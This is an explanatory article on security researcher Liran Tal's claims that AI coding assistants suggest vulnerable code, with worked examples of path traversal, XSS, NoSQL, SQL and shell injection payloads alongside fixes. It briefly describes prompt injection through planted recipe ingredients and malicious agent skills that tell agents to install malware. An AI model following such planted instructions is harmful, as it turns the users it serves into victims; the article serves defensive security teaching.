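# Liran Tal on insecure code from AI coding assistants

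## Liran Tal, his role at Snyk and his argument in outline

Liran Tal is a software developer and security researcher who specialises in JavaScript and in Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript on servers. He leads developer relations at Snyk, a company that sells security tools to programmers. Since 2023 he has argued that AI coding assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot suggest vulnerable code, and that developers should review and scan whatever these tools give them. He makes this argument mostly by working through examples in posts and talks.

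Tal was established in Node.js security before AI coding assistants appeared. His profile on GitHub, the code-hosting site, lists his books *Essential Node.js Security* and O'Reilly's *Serverless Security*, the second written with Guy Podjarny. Podjarny founded Snyk with two others in 2015, according to Contrary Research. GitHub made Tal a GitHub Star, a title for prominent members of its community, and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts the Node.js project, named him its Pathfinder for Security, according to the speaker notes for *AI Hallucinations and Manipulation* (2023), a webinar he gave with his Snyk colleague Maple. GitHub also makes Copilot, one of the two tools he criticises most, and in March 2023 he co-hosted a public conversation with GitHub's chief executive. He does not oppose assistants, and calls them "a great productivity boost" in *Will You Accept These GPT 4o Secure Coding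 Recommendations?*, a post on his own Node.js security blog.

Tal joined Snyk as a developer advocate in December 2018 and became head of developer relations in October 2025, if the copy of his CV on Stackforce is right. Snyk's website still lists him as a director. His job is part teaching and part marketing. He shows programmers how attacks work, and often shows them Snyk's product detecting the flaw. Snyk sells software that looks for vulnerabilities in a company's own code and in the open-source packages it uses, and suggests fixes. Its code scanner, Snyk Code, runs inside the programmer's editor, and the company has since added a scanner for AI agents.

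### Code that works and code that is safe

Tal's argument depends on a difference that is easy to miss when a program seems to run well. Take this line of JavaScript, which builds a query in SQL, the language of most databases. It comes from a small test application in Tal, Kloos and colleagues' *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026):

```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + username + "'"
```

If a visitor types `alice`, the query returns Alice's record, and a developer who tries a few names will see nothing wrong. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the query selects every user whose name is empty *or* for whom 1 equals 1, which is everybody. A safe version also returns Alice's record for `alice`, but it reads `WHERE username = ?` and passes the name to the database separately, so the database treats it as a name whatever characters it contains.

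The flaw is an injection, in which the program interprets untrusted input as code or as part of a command. Injection can happen in SQL, in a shell (the program that runs typed system commands) and elsewhere. Security people say such a flaw needs both a source, where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink, the sensitive operation it reaches. In the test application the query went to a dummy function that only printed it, so there was no sink and no vulnerability. All 25 runs of Anthropic's Claude models on that application reported SQL injection anyway. When Tal complains that models lack context, he often means that they do not follow the data to where it ends up.

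Path traversal and cross-site scripting (XSS) also recur in his examples. Path traversal lets a user-supplied file name reach files outside the intended folder, usually with `../`, which means "go up one folder". XSS lets an attacker run scripts in another user's browser through a web page. The usual defence against XSS is output encoding, or escaping, which replaces characters that have special meaning, such as `<`, so that the browser treats the input as text. An insecure default is a setting or omission that leaves a program exposed unless someone changes it, such as a login page that allows unlimited guesses. Static application security testing (SAST), which Snyk Code performs, automatically analyses code for vulnerabilities without running it. Much of this analysis consists of tracing paths from sources to sinks.

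An AI coding assistant uses a language model to suggest or write code. A coding agent is an assistant that plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps with little human input. Many agents connect to outside tools, including security scanners, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Vibe coding means building software by prompting a model and accepting its code with little or no reading. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the term at the start of 2025, according to ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them*.

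### The argument

Tal does not set his case out formally, but his posts and talks add up to four steps:

1. People already write vulnerable code.
2. Developers copy code they have not inspected, once from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and now from assistants.
3. Language models do not reliably judge whether code is secure in the place where it will run.
4. So all code needs review and scanning, whoever or whatever wrote it.

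Tal's evidence about people comes from a login page he demonstrates in the talk *Can Machines Dream of Secure Code?*. The page belongs to a small Node.js application that checks a username and password against MongoDB, a database that does not use SQL. The right password opens the admin page, and a wrong one produces an error. Tal then sends the server an object in the password field, where it expects text. MongoDB accepts search conditions as objects, so an attacker can submit `{"$ne": ""}`, which means "not equal to an empty string", in place of a password. With this attack, called NoSQL injection, the database checks only that the account has a password, and the attacker is logged in. Tal then shows a similar hole in the authentication code of Rocket.Chat, a popular open-source chat platform.

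Rocket.Chat is a good example because its code was public and its developers were not beginners. But it is a single case, so it shows that competent people miss such flaws, which few would dispute, but not how often they do or whether an assistant would do better or worse. The abstract for the 2024 edition of the talk at DevBcn, a developer conference in Barcelona, claims only that humans get secure code wrong "time and time again" and that machines get it wrong too.

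In *What are AI hallucinations and why should developers care?* (2023), on Snyk's blog, Tal illustrates copying with a flaw that Snyk's researchers named ZipSlip. A program that unpacks an archive usually writes each file to a destination folder under the name given in the archive. If an attacker has named a file `../../evil.sh`, a program that doesn't check the name writes the file outside that folder, perhaps over a program that the machine will later run. The attacker can then take control of the machine. The flaw was widespread, and a Stack Overflow answer that contained it was highly upvoted, presumably because the code succeeded in unpacking readers' archives.

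Tal then draws an analogy to assistants. According to the outline of a later version of the same talk for the developer network WeAreDevelopers, developers went from pasting Stack Overflow answers to installing packages from npm, the main library of JavaScript code, and then to accepting what ChatGPT or Copilot wrote. In each case somebody runs code that they did not write and may not have read. The analogy fits the developers' habit better than it fits the code. A Stack Overflow answer is public, so anyone who spots a security flaw can warn later readers in a comment, but an assistant generates each suggestion for one person, and nobody else may ever see it. This difference arguably makes Tal's worry stronger, but it also means that the ZipSlip story cannot be used to estimate how often assistants produce such code.

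His language about models is blunter. In the August 2023 post he wrote that they "lack the human ability to recognize security implications in various contexts". In the GPT-4o post, after two attempted repairs had failed, he concluded that the model is "not a security tool, it's a text generation tool". Tal's examples test two different abilities. Sometimes he asks an assistant to write code and finds a security hole in the result; at other times he shows ChatGPT flawed code and asks for its opinion. A model might well write a security hole and still recognise it when asked, so failure at one task is weak evidence of failure at the other. This part of his argument is also the most likely to be out of date, since he took his examples from the models of 2023 and 2024.

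Tal's closing advice in 2023 was to rigorously review all code, "auto-generated by an AI or written by a human", use SAST and keep training developers. If people write vulnerable code and paste in more of it unread, that advice is sound even if assistants are as careful as the average programmer. His claim about models also supports the stronger thesis that assistants make matters worse. Tal took up that thesis in *How to mitigate security issues in GenAI code and LLM integrations* (2024), citing Stanford research in which developers with AI tools wrote significantly less secure code. The claim also rules out the obvious, easier alternative of having a model check the code. Snyk has a commercial stake in ruling that out, because a model that could review code reliably would compete with its scanner.

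### Posts and talks since 2023

Before Tal spoke about AI assistants, he gave talks on the flaws he later found in the output of ChatGPT and Copilot. His own list, *Liran Tal's portfolio of public speaking engagements*, includes several talks in 2022 on how attackers break applications built with React, a popular library for web interfaces. It also includes "Char Wars: The Path Traversal Strikes Back", a talk he gave at five events between March and June 2023. It is natural for a specialist to look for flaws he knows, but his demonstrations therefore sample his own field and not the whole range of what assistants write.

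"Can Machines Dream of Secure Code?" first appears on the list on June 20, 2023, in Hebrew and with a longer title. Tal gave the talk at least eight times up to September 2024, including the English version at the Node.js fwdays conference on December 2, 2023. The post on hallucinations followed on August 16, 2023, and *GitHub Copilot code security* (2023), about XSS in React code, came out on October 19. By October 29, Snyk was releasing videos of parts of the session with Simon Maple, then its principal developer advocate. The Linux Foundation's recording, which Snyk sponsored, dates from November 8, and Tal lists the same title at the security conference Black Hat on November 16.

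In 2024 he widened the subject. His post of September 11 that year begins with a Copilot suggestion open to command injection, then moves to programs that pass a language model's answers straight into a web page or a database. The GPT-4o post is undated, but it lists Claude 3.5 among the latest models, which places it after the middle of 2024. The term "vibe coding" dates from 2025, so his posts on it are from that year or later. Posts on these subjects were never the bulk of his output. Those under his name at Snyk between April and September 2024 include guides to installing Java on a Mac and securing a REST API.

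By then the tools were changing from assistants that suggest a few lines into agents that act, and Tal turned his attention to agents. He began looking into MCP in March 2025, he recalls in *These Aren't the Tools You're Looking For* (2025), and soon had a running joke that the S in MCP stands for security. In February 2026 Snyk published a study of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. Tal is the last of six authors on the research version, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues' *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, which covers 3,984 skills and reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads. The headline of Snyk's blog version (2026) gives 1,467 malicious payloads. That is 37% of the skills examined, the same share that Tal's abstract for a June 2026 talk, on Tessl's *Liran Tal* page, gives for skills with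 malware or other weaknesses. The headline figure therefore seems to count all flawed skills, most of which are not malicious.

This newer work concerns deliberate attacks. In the 2023 demonstrations, a coding assistant gave a developer insecure code without anyone intending harm, whereas the 2026 talk, "Your AI Agent Installed Malware Because a SKILL.md Told It To", covers an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to follow. Much of Tal's writing is now about software supply chain attacks. Of the twelve newest entries on Snyk's *Liran Tal* page, dated February to August 2026, seven report on compromised packages and none demonstrates an assistant producing vulnerable code.

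Tal later returned to the question of what models can judge, this time with measurements. *VulnBench JS 1.0*, which he and four Snyk colleagues released in June 2026, tested whether Claude models report the same flaws when they scan the same code five times. In October, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), again all Snyk employees, published a larger comparison, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*. On 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications, Snyk Code found 89 and Anthropic's agent Claude Code, in its best configuration, found 85. Together they found 101, and Tal and his colleagues concluded that neither was sufficient alone. These results narrow the third step of his 2023 argument, which treated a model as a text generator that cannot do security work. Models can find many vulnerabilities when someone sets them to look, but they miss some that a scanner catches.

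## Demonstrations of vulnerable code from ChatGPT and Copilot

Between August 2023 and May 2025, Tal published four main demonstrations of AI assistants writing vulnerable code. They differ a good deal in strength. One has a flaw that is plain from a single line of code, but in another, the library the code uses probably blocks the attack he describes.

### A file name that leaves its folder

In the August 2023 post on hallucinations, on Snyk's blog, Tal imagines a developer who asks ChatGPT for a function that fetches files from a folder, using a name that a user supplies. In the code he gives, a function called `getFile` builds the path to the file in one line:

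```
const filePath = path.join(__dirname, fileName);
```

The code then reads the file at that path and returns its contents as text. `__dirname` is the folder that holds the running script. `path.join` combines the folder and the file name, and each `..` removes the folder before it. If the script is in `/srv/app`, the name `notes.txt` gives `/srv/app/notes.txt`, as the developer intended. Tal's attack uses the name `../../etc/passwd`. Its two `..` segments remove `app` and `srv`, leaving `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Linux lists its user accounts. If the script is in a deeper folder, the attacker can add more `..` segments. Extra ones don't change the result, because the top folder counts as its own parent.

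Tal then offers a function called `getFileSafe`, which rejects any name that contains `..`. He says it is still open to other attacks and invites readers to guess them. One such attack is to request `.env`, the file in which many Node.js applications keep their passwords and keys, because the function still gives access to everything in `__dirname`, the script's own folder. A symbolic link inside the folder, which is a file that points to another location, could also give access to files outside it. The check also rejects harmless names such as `report..final.txt`.

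A sturdier version keeps public files in a folder of their own, works out where the name leads and only then decides:

```
const root = path.resolve('public');
const full = path.resolve(root, fileName);
if (!full.startsWith(root + path.sep)) {
    throw new Error('Illegal path');
}
```

`path.sep` is the slash between folders. Without it, `../public-old/keys.txt` would pass, because `/srv/app/public-old` also begins with `/srv/app/public`. Symbolic links would still need a separate check.

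`getFile` is vulnerable if users choose the file name, as they do in the imagined request. ChatGPT may not have written it, though. Tal introduces the code with "suppose" and reserves the words "a real example" for a later ChatGPT answer about serving files with Fastify, a web framework for Node.js. An assistant could still plausibly have written the code, since people make this kind of mistake too. Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) found one path traversal pattern in several Node.js projects whose developers seemed unaware of the danger.

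### Escaping text in a React component

The React post of October 2023 is the most detailed of the four. React normally protects a page against XSS. If a component contains `<p>{comment}</p>`, React inserts the comment as text, so a `<script>` tag that a visitor typed appears as harmless characters. A feature with a deliberately off-putting name, `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, removes this protection. The developer gives React a string, and the browser parses it as HTML, including any tags or attributes that came from a user. The feature exists for cases such as formatted text from a trusted source.

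Tal's component uses it to display a screenshot, with this template:

```
<img src=${database.authorScreenshotURL} alt=${authorScreenshotDescription} />
```

Each `${...}` inserts the value of a variable. The description, written by a user, goes into `alt`, the text shown when the browser can't display the image. The template has no quotation marks around the value. HTML permits this, but the value then ends at the first space, and the browser reads whatever follows as another attribute of the image.

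Tal knows he needs output encoding, so he starts typing a function called `escapeCrossSiteScripting`, and Copilot fills in a body that encodes `<`, `>` and `&`. He applies the function to the description and repeats an attack that had worked before, `\"<img src=x onError=alert(1)`. If the attack worked, `alert(1)` would open a pop-up, the usual proof that an attacker's script has run, but nothing happens. He then puts an `s` and a space in front and changes `onError` to `onLoad`, and the pop-up appears.

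Tal attributes the first attack's failure to the encoded angle brackets, but HTML's rules suggest another cause. In an unquoted attribute value, `<` is an ordinary character and doesn't open a new element, so in both attacks the handler becomes an attribute of the existing screenshot. A browser runs `onError` when an image fails to load and `onLoad` when it succeeds. If the screenshot loaded normally, the first attack failed because `onError` never ran, not because the function escaped the brackets. This doesn't explain why the attack worked before the escaping was added, unless the screenshot was missing at the time.

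Next Tal puts quotation marks around the value. Now only a matching quotation mark can end it, but Copilot's function leaves quotation marks alone, so the attacker can supply one. The previous attack fails because the template's own closing mark ends up inside the script and spoils it. Tal gets around that with `s \" onLoad=alert(1); //`, which turns the attribute into this:

```
alt="s \" onLoad=alert(1); //"
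```

A backslash has no special meaning in HTML, so the value of `alt` stops at `s \` and the handler becomes a new attribute. The space before the two slashes ends the handler's unquoted value, which is enough to keep the leftover quotation mark out of the JavaScript. Tal instead explains the slashes as a JavaScript comment that hides the mark.

In the last round, Tal again removes the quotation marks around the attribute's value and starts a new function, `escapeHTML`. Copilot's suggestion now also encodes single and double quotation marks, but an attacker doesn't need them when the attribute is unquoted. The function leaves the text `s onLoad=alert(1)` unchanged, and the pop-up appears again.

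| Copilot's function | Unquoted: `alt=...` | Quoted: `alt="..."` |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (encodes `<`, `>`, `&`) | Broken by `s \"<img src=x onLoad=alert(1)` | Broken by `s \" onLoad=alert(1); //` |
| Fuller (also encodes quotation marks) | Broken by `s onLoad=alert(1)` | Not tested by Tal; should hold |

Tal never tries the fuller function with a quoted attribute. With that combination, an attacker who typed `s" onLoad=alert(1)` would produce `alt="s&quot; onLoad=alert(1)"`. The browser displays `&quot;` as a quotation mark but does not end the value there. Spaces don't end a quoted value either, according to OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security non-profit. So the combination should prevent the attack, at least in `alt`, which OWASP lists among the safe attributes. It would not prevent an attack in an attribute such as `onclick`, because the browser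 decodes `&quot;` before it runs the script.

The last vulnerability therefore requires both Copilot's function and a template that leaves the attribute unquoted, and the template was there before Copilot suggested anything. The fuller function encodes the five characters that OWASP lists for text between tags; for attributes, OWASP advises adding quotation marks. A human programmer asked for `escapeHTML` without seeing the component would probably have written much the same function. Copilot could have been more cautious, however. An older OWASP guide, *CRV2 ContextEncHTMLAttribute*, recommends encoding everything except letters and digits because developers so often leave attributes unquoted, and a function that did this would have blocked all of Tal's attacks.

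Tal concludes that "context is key". The missing fourth test would have supported him, since it shows the same function failing in one template and working in another. It would also have made the example weaker evidence against Copilot. The weak function is better evidence, because it fails even when the developer has quoted the attribute properly.

The simplest safe version omits the dangerous feature and writes `alt={authorScreenshotDescription}` in an ordinary React image tag. For components that must accept HTML, Tal recommends DOMPurify, a library that strips out the dangerous parts. In this component, DOMPurify would have to clean the finished tag rather than the description alone, because `s onLoad=alert(1)` contains no HTML to remove and only becomes dangerous inside the template. OWASP warns that changing content after sanitising it can undo the protection.

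### A recipe name in a shell command

The program in Tal's post of September 2024 is a kitchen helper written in Python. A user lists some ingredients, a language model replies with up to five recipes, and the program passes the name of the first one to a script that looks up related information. Tal describes this step in a comment, and Copilot suggests the code:

```
exec_result = os.system("bash recipesList.sh {}".format(first_recipe['name']))
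```

`os.system` passes the whole string to the shell. Tal doesn't show an attack on this line, but one is easy to construct. If the recipe is called `soup; cat /etc/passwd`, the shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command, so it runs the script and then prints the list of user accounts. Harmless names can also break the command. If the recipe is called "Mac & Cheese", the shell runs the script on `Mac` in the background and then looks for a program called `Cheese`.

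The model writes the recipe name, so an attacker can't type it directly. An attacker can instead use prompt injection, planting text among the ingredients that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions. Tal's program tells the model to treat the ingredients as potentially dangerous, but the model may not comply, and the safety of a shell command should not depend on whether it does.

The post doesn't print a corrected line. The usual one is no longer than Copilot's:

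```
subprocess.run(["bash", "recipesList.sh", first_recipe["name"]])
```

Python now passes the name as a single argument, and no shell reads it as part of a command. "Mac & Cheese" therefore reaches the script intact, though the script must still handle its argument safely. Of the four examples, this is the clearest case against an assistant. Tal needed to run a shell script, but the task didn't require pasting text into a command, and the flaw is entirely in the line Copilot suggested. He doesn't show a working exploit, so although the line is dangerous and an attacker's input could plausibly reach it, the attack is untested.

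The post's other two programs pass a model's answers into a web page or a database. Tal presents both as ordinary application code and doesn't say that an assistant wrote either. They illustrate a different problem, developers trusting a model's output in a way they would never trust a visitor's input. The SQL attack looks unlikely to work as printed, because the query encloses the answer in double quotation marks and the attack begins with a single quotation mark.

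### An upload endpoint from ChatGPT

The fourth demonstration is Snyk's *Vibe Coding a Node.js File Upload API Results in Security Vulnerability*. Tal is its author: Snyk lists the article under his name, with the date May 6, 2025. He asks ChatGPT to write an endpoint, an address at which a server accepts requests, so that users of a Fastify application can upload files to `/api/uploads`. He says only that the version of ChatGPT was a modern one. The important lines of its answer are these:

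```
const filePath = path.join(uploadDir, data.filename);
const writeStream = fs.createWriteStream(filePath);
```

`data.filename` is the name that came with the upload, so this looks like the same problem as in `getFile`, except that the program writes a file instead of reading one. Tal says nothing would stop a user from naming a file `../../app.js` and overwriting part of the application.

The listing can't run as printed. It declares `fastify` twice, as an import and as a constant, which JavaScript forbids, and it calls a function, `Fastify`, that it never defines. Importing `Fastify` with a capital letter would fix both errors. ChatGPT may have made the mistake, or it may have been introduced later, and it doesn't affect security. But Tal introduces the listing as "the working code", and he reports no actual attack on it.

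Such an attack would probably have failed. ChatGPT's code reads uploads with a plugin called @fastify/multipart, which, according to Fastify's documentation, relies on another package, @fastify/busboy. That package's `preservePath` setting controls whether folder names in an uploaded file's name are kept. Fastify's documentation and an earlier copy of it both give the default as `false`, and ChatGPT's code doesn't change it. In the package's tests, in Bucci's *More automated tests*, the folder names are stripped, so `path/subpath` becomes `subpath` and `..` becomes an empty string. By the same rule, `../../app.js` becomes `app.js`, and the file is saved in the uploads folder as intended.

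The library, not ChatGPT's code, stops the user by stripping folders from the path. Turning on `preservePath` would create the vulnerability that Tal describes. In his GPT-4o post, Tal discusses a Node.js function that strips folders in the same way, and says that whether this is enough depends on the rest of the program. Here he doesn't mention that the library does it. Snyk's scanner flagged the code as path traversal when he saved the file, but that was probably a false alarm, similar to the SQL injection that Claude models reported in the VulnBench test application.

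Experiments on other software also suggest that path traversal through the file name has become hard to carry out. In *(In)Security of File Uploads in Node.js*, Oz, Acar and colleagues (2024) tried 13 kinds of malicious upload on 11 real applications, and all 11 resisted this attack. The researchers did not test @fastify/multipart. Six of the applications did accept files with a faked type, and the endpoint ChatGPT generated does not check the type.

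The code has another weakness, which the stripping does not fix. If two people upload `invoice.pdf`, the second file replaces the first. The plugin's own example also saves files under the name the user supplied, though Fastify adds a comment warning developers not to overwrite sensitive files. Snyk had published much the same code without such a warning in *How to handle Node.js file uploads with Fastify* (Aso, 2022), a tutorial on its blog that writes each upload to the uploads folder under `part.filename`. An assistant trained on public tutorials could hardly have learned a safer method from this one.

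The safe version ignores the user's name and lets the server invent one, as Oz and colleagues recommend:

```
const filePath = path.join(uploadDir, crypto.randomUUID());
```

This prevents path traversal and accidental overwriting, whatever the library's settings. The application can keep the original name in a database if it needs to show it to the user. It should still check the file's type.

### Insecure defaults in vibe-coded applications

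In all four demonstrations, one can point to a bad line of code. Insecure defaults are harder to find by reading the code, because the fault is often something missing from it. Tal touches on them in *A break from Node.js, Let's talk about AI Security Pitfalls*, an issue of his Node.js Security newsletter, where he comments on a man called Leo who had vibe-coded an online service and run into trouble. Tal names cross-origin settings, hard-coded keys and missing rate limits. An application with all three faults may still work perfectly in a demonstration. Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading another site's replies, but open cross-origin settings on a server allow this. A hard-coded key is a password for an outside service, written into the program, where anybody who obtains the code can copy it. Without rate limits, an attacker can keep guessing passwords or run up the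 owner's bills.

Tal gives Leo's story a sentence or two and did not test the application himself. He also does not establish which faults the model introduced and which Leo did. The newsletter's second case is a flying game that the independent developer Pieter Levels vibe-coded, which exposed players' IP addresses in a public server log. In the same issue, Tal mentions that xAI, a large AI company, had leaked API keys, so careless handling of keys is not limited to amateurs using chatbots.

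Defaults can also help the developer. The upload endpoint has insecure defaults of the kind Tal lists, with no login and no rate limit. But while @fastify/busboy allows files of any size, the plugin built on it limits each file to about one megabyte, which Fastify says is for security reasons. ChatGPT's code inherits that limit without setting it explicitly, just as it inherits the stripping of folder names.

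### What single examples can show

One real example is enough to establish that a flaw occurs. Copilot's `os.system` line shows that its suggestions are not safe to accept unread, even if the next thousand are flawless. That may be all a developer needs to know when deciding whether to read the code before running it.

Tal's demonstrations don't show how often the assistants write insecure code. He doesn't state in his posts how many suggestions he looked at, and the same prompt can produce different code on another day. If an assistant wrote insecure code one time in twenty, someone who made twenty independent requests would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one insecure answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). A post about that answer would read just like a post about an assistant that failed every time. Tal also picks his requests from his own field, which works well for teaching but makes them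 a poor sample.

Tal's August 2023 post on Snyk's blog uses examples from Luke Hinds, a specialist in software supply chain security, to show that ChatGPT overlooks flaws in code it is given. They include weak random numbers in the Go language and unsafe use of a temporary folder. These examples cover more languages and kinds of flaw than Tal's own, but like his, they come without a total number of tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT misses flaws.

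The demonstrations also don't compare assistants with human programmers. Aso's tutorial saved uploads in the same way as ChatGPT's endpoint, two and a half years earlier, but one tutorial can't show how often people do this any more than one demonstration can for assistants. Finding out whether assistants are better or worse than programmers, or whether newer models have improved, requires choosing the tasks in advance, running all of them and counting the failures.

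## Why assistants repeat insecure patterns, and how often

An AI coding assistant can pick up an insecure pattern from the public code its model learned from, or from the project a developer has open. Developers can clean up their own project but can't edit a model's training data. Tal wrote about training data in 2023. His Snyk colleague Randall Degges demonstrated in 2024 that an assistant can copy insecure patterns from an open project, and Tal later repeated that conclusion. Researchers have since tested both explanations, and others have counted how often the assistants' code is vulnerable.

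### Patterns from public code

In his August 2023 post on Snyk's blog, Tal attributes insecure suggestions to training data. He writes that Copilot learned from essentially all the public code GitHub could access, and that some of that code is insecure. A model that continues code the way people usually write it will also repeat their common mistakes.

Tal's explanation of insecure code doesn't fit the post's stated subject, hallucination. He defines a hallucination as output "not explicitly present in its training data", yet he says assistants write insecure code because it is present there. By his own account, `getFile` is the opposite of a hallucination, because the model reproduced a common pattern. His definition is also too broad, since it would cover any correct program that nobody had written before. People usually mean something false or invented, such as the name of a package that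 doesn't exist. A developer who tries to install such a package will probably get an error, whereas insecure code runs without one.

Tal also says that ChatGPT always tries to produce a next word, even one that makes no sense. That might explain the wrong sum he shows in the post, but not why working code would be insecure. The training-data explanation is better, and researchers can test it.

In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) traced one insecure pattern from people to models: a small Node.js server that sends out the files in a folder. It adds the path from the web address to the folder's path, with the same flaw as `getFile`. The researchers collected 40,546 GitHub projects that matched their keywords, and a static scanner flagged 8,397 files. They got 4,489 of these running and requested a marker file placed outside each server's folder, which 1,756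 of them returned.

The oldest copy they found dates from 2010, on GitHub's service for sharing snippets. In 2012, 2014 and 2018, commenters warned that it was vulnerable, and the last two times another developer replied that it was safe. The pattern also spread to several Node.js courses and to Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has had more than 758,000 views. The developers who called it safe had probably tested it with a browser or with curl, a command-line tool. Both normally remove `../` from an address before sending it, so the attack seems to fail.

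The researchers then asked eight chatbot versions to write such a server without third-party libraries, ten times each. Of the 80 answers, 76 were vulnerable (95%). When they asked the chatbots to secure the code, 42 answers were still vulnerable (52.5%). In a separate trial, they asked for a secure server from the start, and 56 of 80 answers were vulnerable (70%).

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the pattern has contaminated the models. Their experiment shows that the chatbots wrote it very often, but not where they got it. Joining a folder to a file name is the obvious way to write this server, so a model, like a person, might arrive at the flaw without having memorised the snippet. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models on data with and without the pattern. The rates also come from one hand-picked task, and from chatbots as old as GPT-3.5.

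More direct evidence of memorised code comes from newer models. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed vulnerable code from real projects and asked six coding agents to write it again from a description. Security experts then examined 20 failed attempts by each agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code, including the vulnerability, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more often than any other agent. The agents had no network access, so they could not have looked the code up. But the experts examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often memorisation leads to insecure code.

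Insecure output may also feed back into training. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) lists such feedback loops among the risks of these models.

### Patterns from the open project

Degges, then Snyk's head of developer relations, published his experiment on February 22, 2024. Copilot had a feature called neighboring tabs, which gave the model code from other files open in the editor. In Degges (2024), *Copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities in your projects*, he types a comment asking for a database query that matches a user's input with a product's name or description. Copilot suggests a query containing this condition:

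```
lower(p.productName) like :input
```

Here `:input` is a placeholder, so the user's text can't change the query. Degges then adds an insecure query to a neighbouring tab and repeats the request word for word. This time Copilot pastes the text straight into the query:

```
lower(product_name) like '%" + lowerInput + "%'"
```

The project has gone from one SQL injection to two, Degges writes. (The safe query lacks a value after its other `like` and would fail as printed, but this is presumably a copying error.)

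Degges compares the effect to the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible disorder in a city encourages more crime by suggesting that nobody minds. The comparison is loose, because Copilot seems to have been copying from a template rather than responding to general disorder. Degges's project already contained many vulnerabilities when Copilot gave its safe answer, and the answer changed after a query of the same kind appeared nearby.

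One pair of answers is weak evidence even for copying. Copilot can give different answers to the same request, so the second suggestion might have been insecure anyway. Degges would have needed to repeat both requests many times, and to try adding harmless code instead of the insecure query. Tal nevertheless opened his September 2024 post with the claim, without a new test, and *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) repeats it, citing Snyk.

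GitHub did not dispute the demonstration. In a statement printed in full in TechTarget's *GitHub Copilot replicating vulnerabilities, insecure code*, the company said that Copilot has a filter that blocks common insecure patterns, including SQL injection. It also said its experiments showed that Copilot's code was "of the same or better quality than the average developer", but it gave no figures, and quality is not the same as security. GitHub conceded that Copilot may sometimes suggest insecure code, and advised taking the same precautions as with code written by a company's own engineers. Degges similarly told TechTarget that assistants "have the exact same problems normal human developers have".

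Controlled studies have since supported Degges. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the existing code. In one experiment, three agents each wrote 96 web applications in repositories that already held unrelated applications. Compared with an empty repository, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

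The effect was far larger in the other experiment, in which five agents filled gaps in real C and C++ projects. In a task from OpenSC, a smart card software project, GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar file and included a bounds check only when that file had one. Over 20 such pairs of tasks, the agents' average success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. Sun and colleagues had picked gaps where a known vulnerability was possible and similar code existed nearby, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary projects.

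Unrelated vulnerabilities made little difference, which again fits the template-copying explanation better than the broken-windows one. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the same in *A.S.E 2.0*, which tested language models that received selected code from a project. Adding one relevant insecure example raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the model could also see the proper safeguard. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. In a further test, coding agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of their runs. They mostly searched for code with a similar function, which helps make a program work but can just as easily turn up an insecure example.

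When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so Tal's statement that models don't recognise security implications needs some refinement. The agents had still written the flawed code, and their original answers rarely included a warning. Asked to explain the code, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. This explanation was given afterwards and may not be the true cause, but it agrees with the experiment.

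### Early measurements and user studies

The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues' *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), which found about 40% of Copilot's programs vulnerable. The researchers had chosen 89 situations in which a programmer could easily introduce a known weakness, so the rate for everything Copilot wrote would presumably have been lower. They also found, more than two years before Degges's demonstration, that secure or vulnerable example functions in the prompt changed the security of Copilot's code.

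Two user studies compared programmers working with and without an assistant, which Pearce and colleagues had not done, and got different results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), the Stanford research that Tal cites, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students program a shopping list in C. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others, which the researchers considered a small effect.

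The tasks may explain much of this difference. Perry and colleagues' participants had to encrypt text, for example, and the obvious code for that may run perfectly and still be insecure. The students managed memory in C, which people also find hard to do safely. Both studies used early OpenAI models, so neither can show how a current agent affects a programmer's work. Tal's September 2024 post mentions only the Stanford result, which makes the evidence seem more one-sided than it was.

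### Measurements in 2026

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, publishes one of the largest regular tests. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models passed 56% of the security tests on average, up from 55% in the first report a year earlier. Of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68%, and six passed between 50% and 53%.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 coding tasks in four programming languages, covering four kinds of flaw. The prompts don't ask the models to pay particular attention to security. In the 2025 edition, models completed a block of code and Veracode used its own scanner to check the result, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

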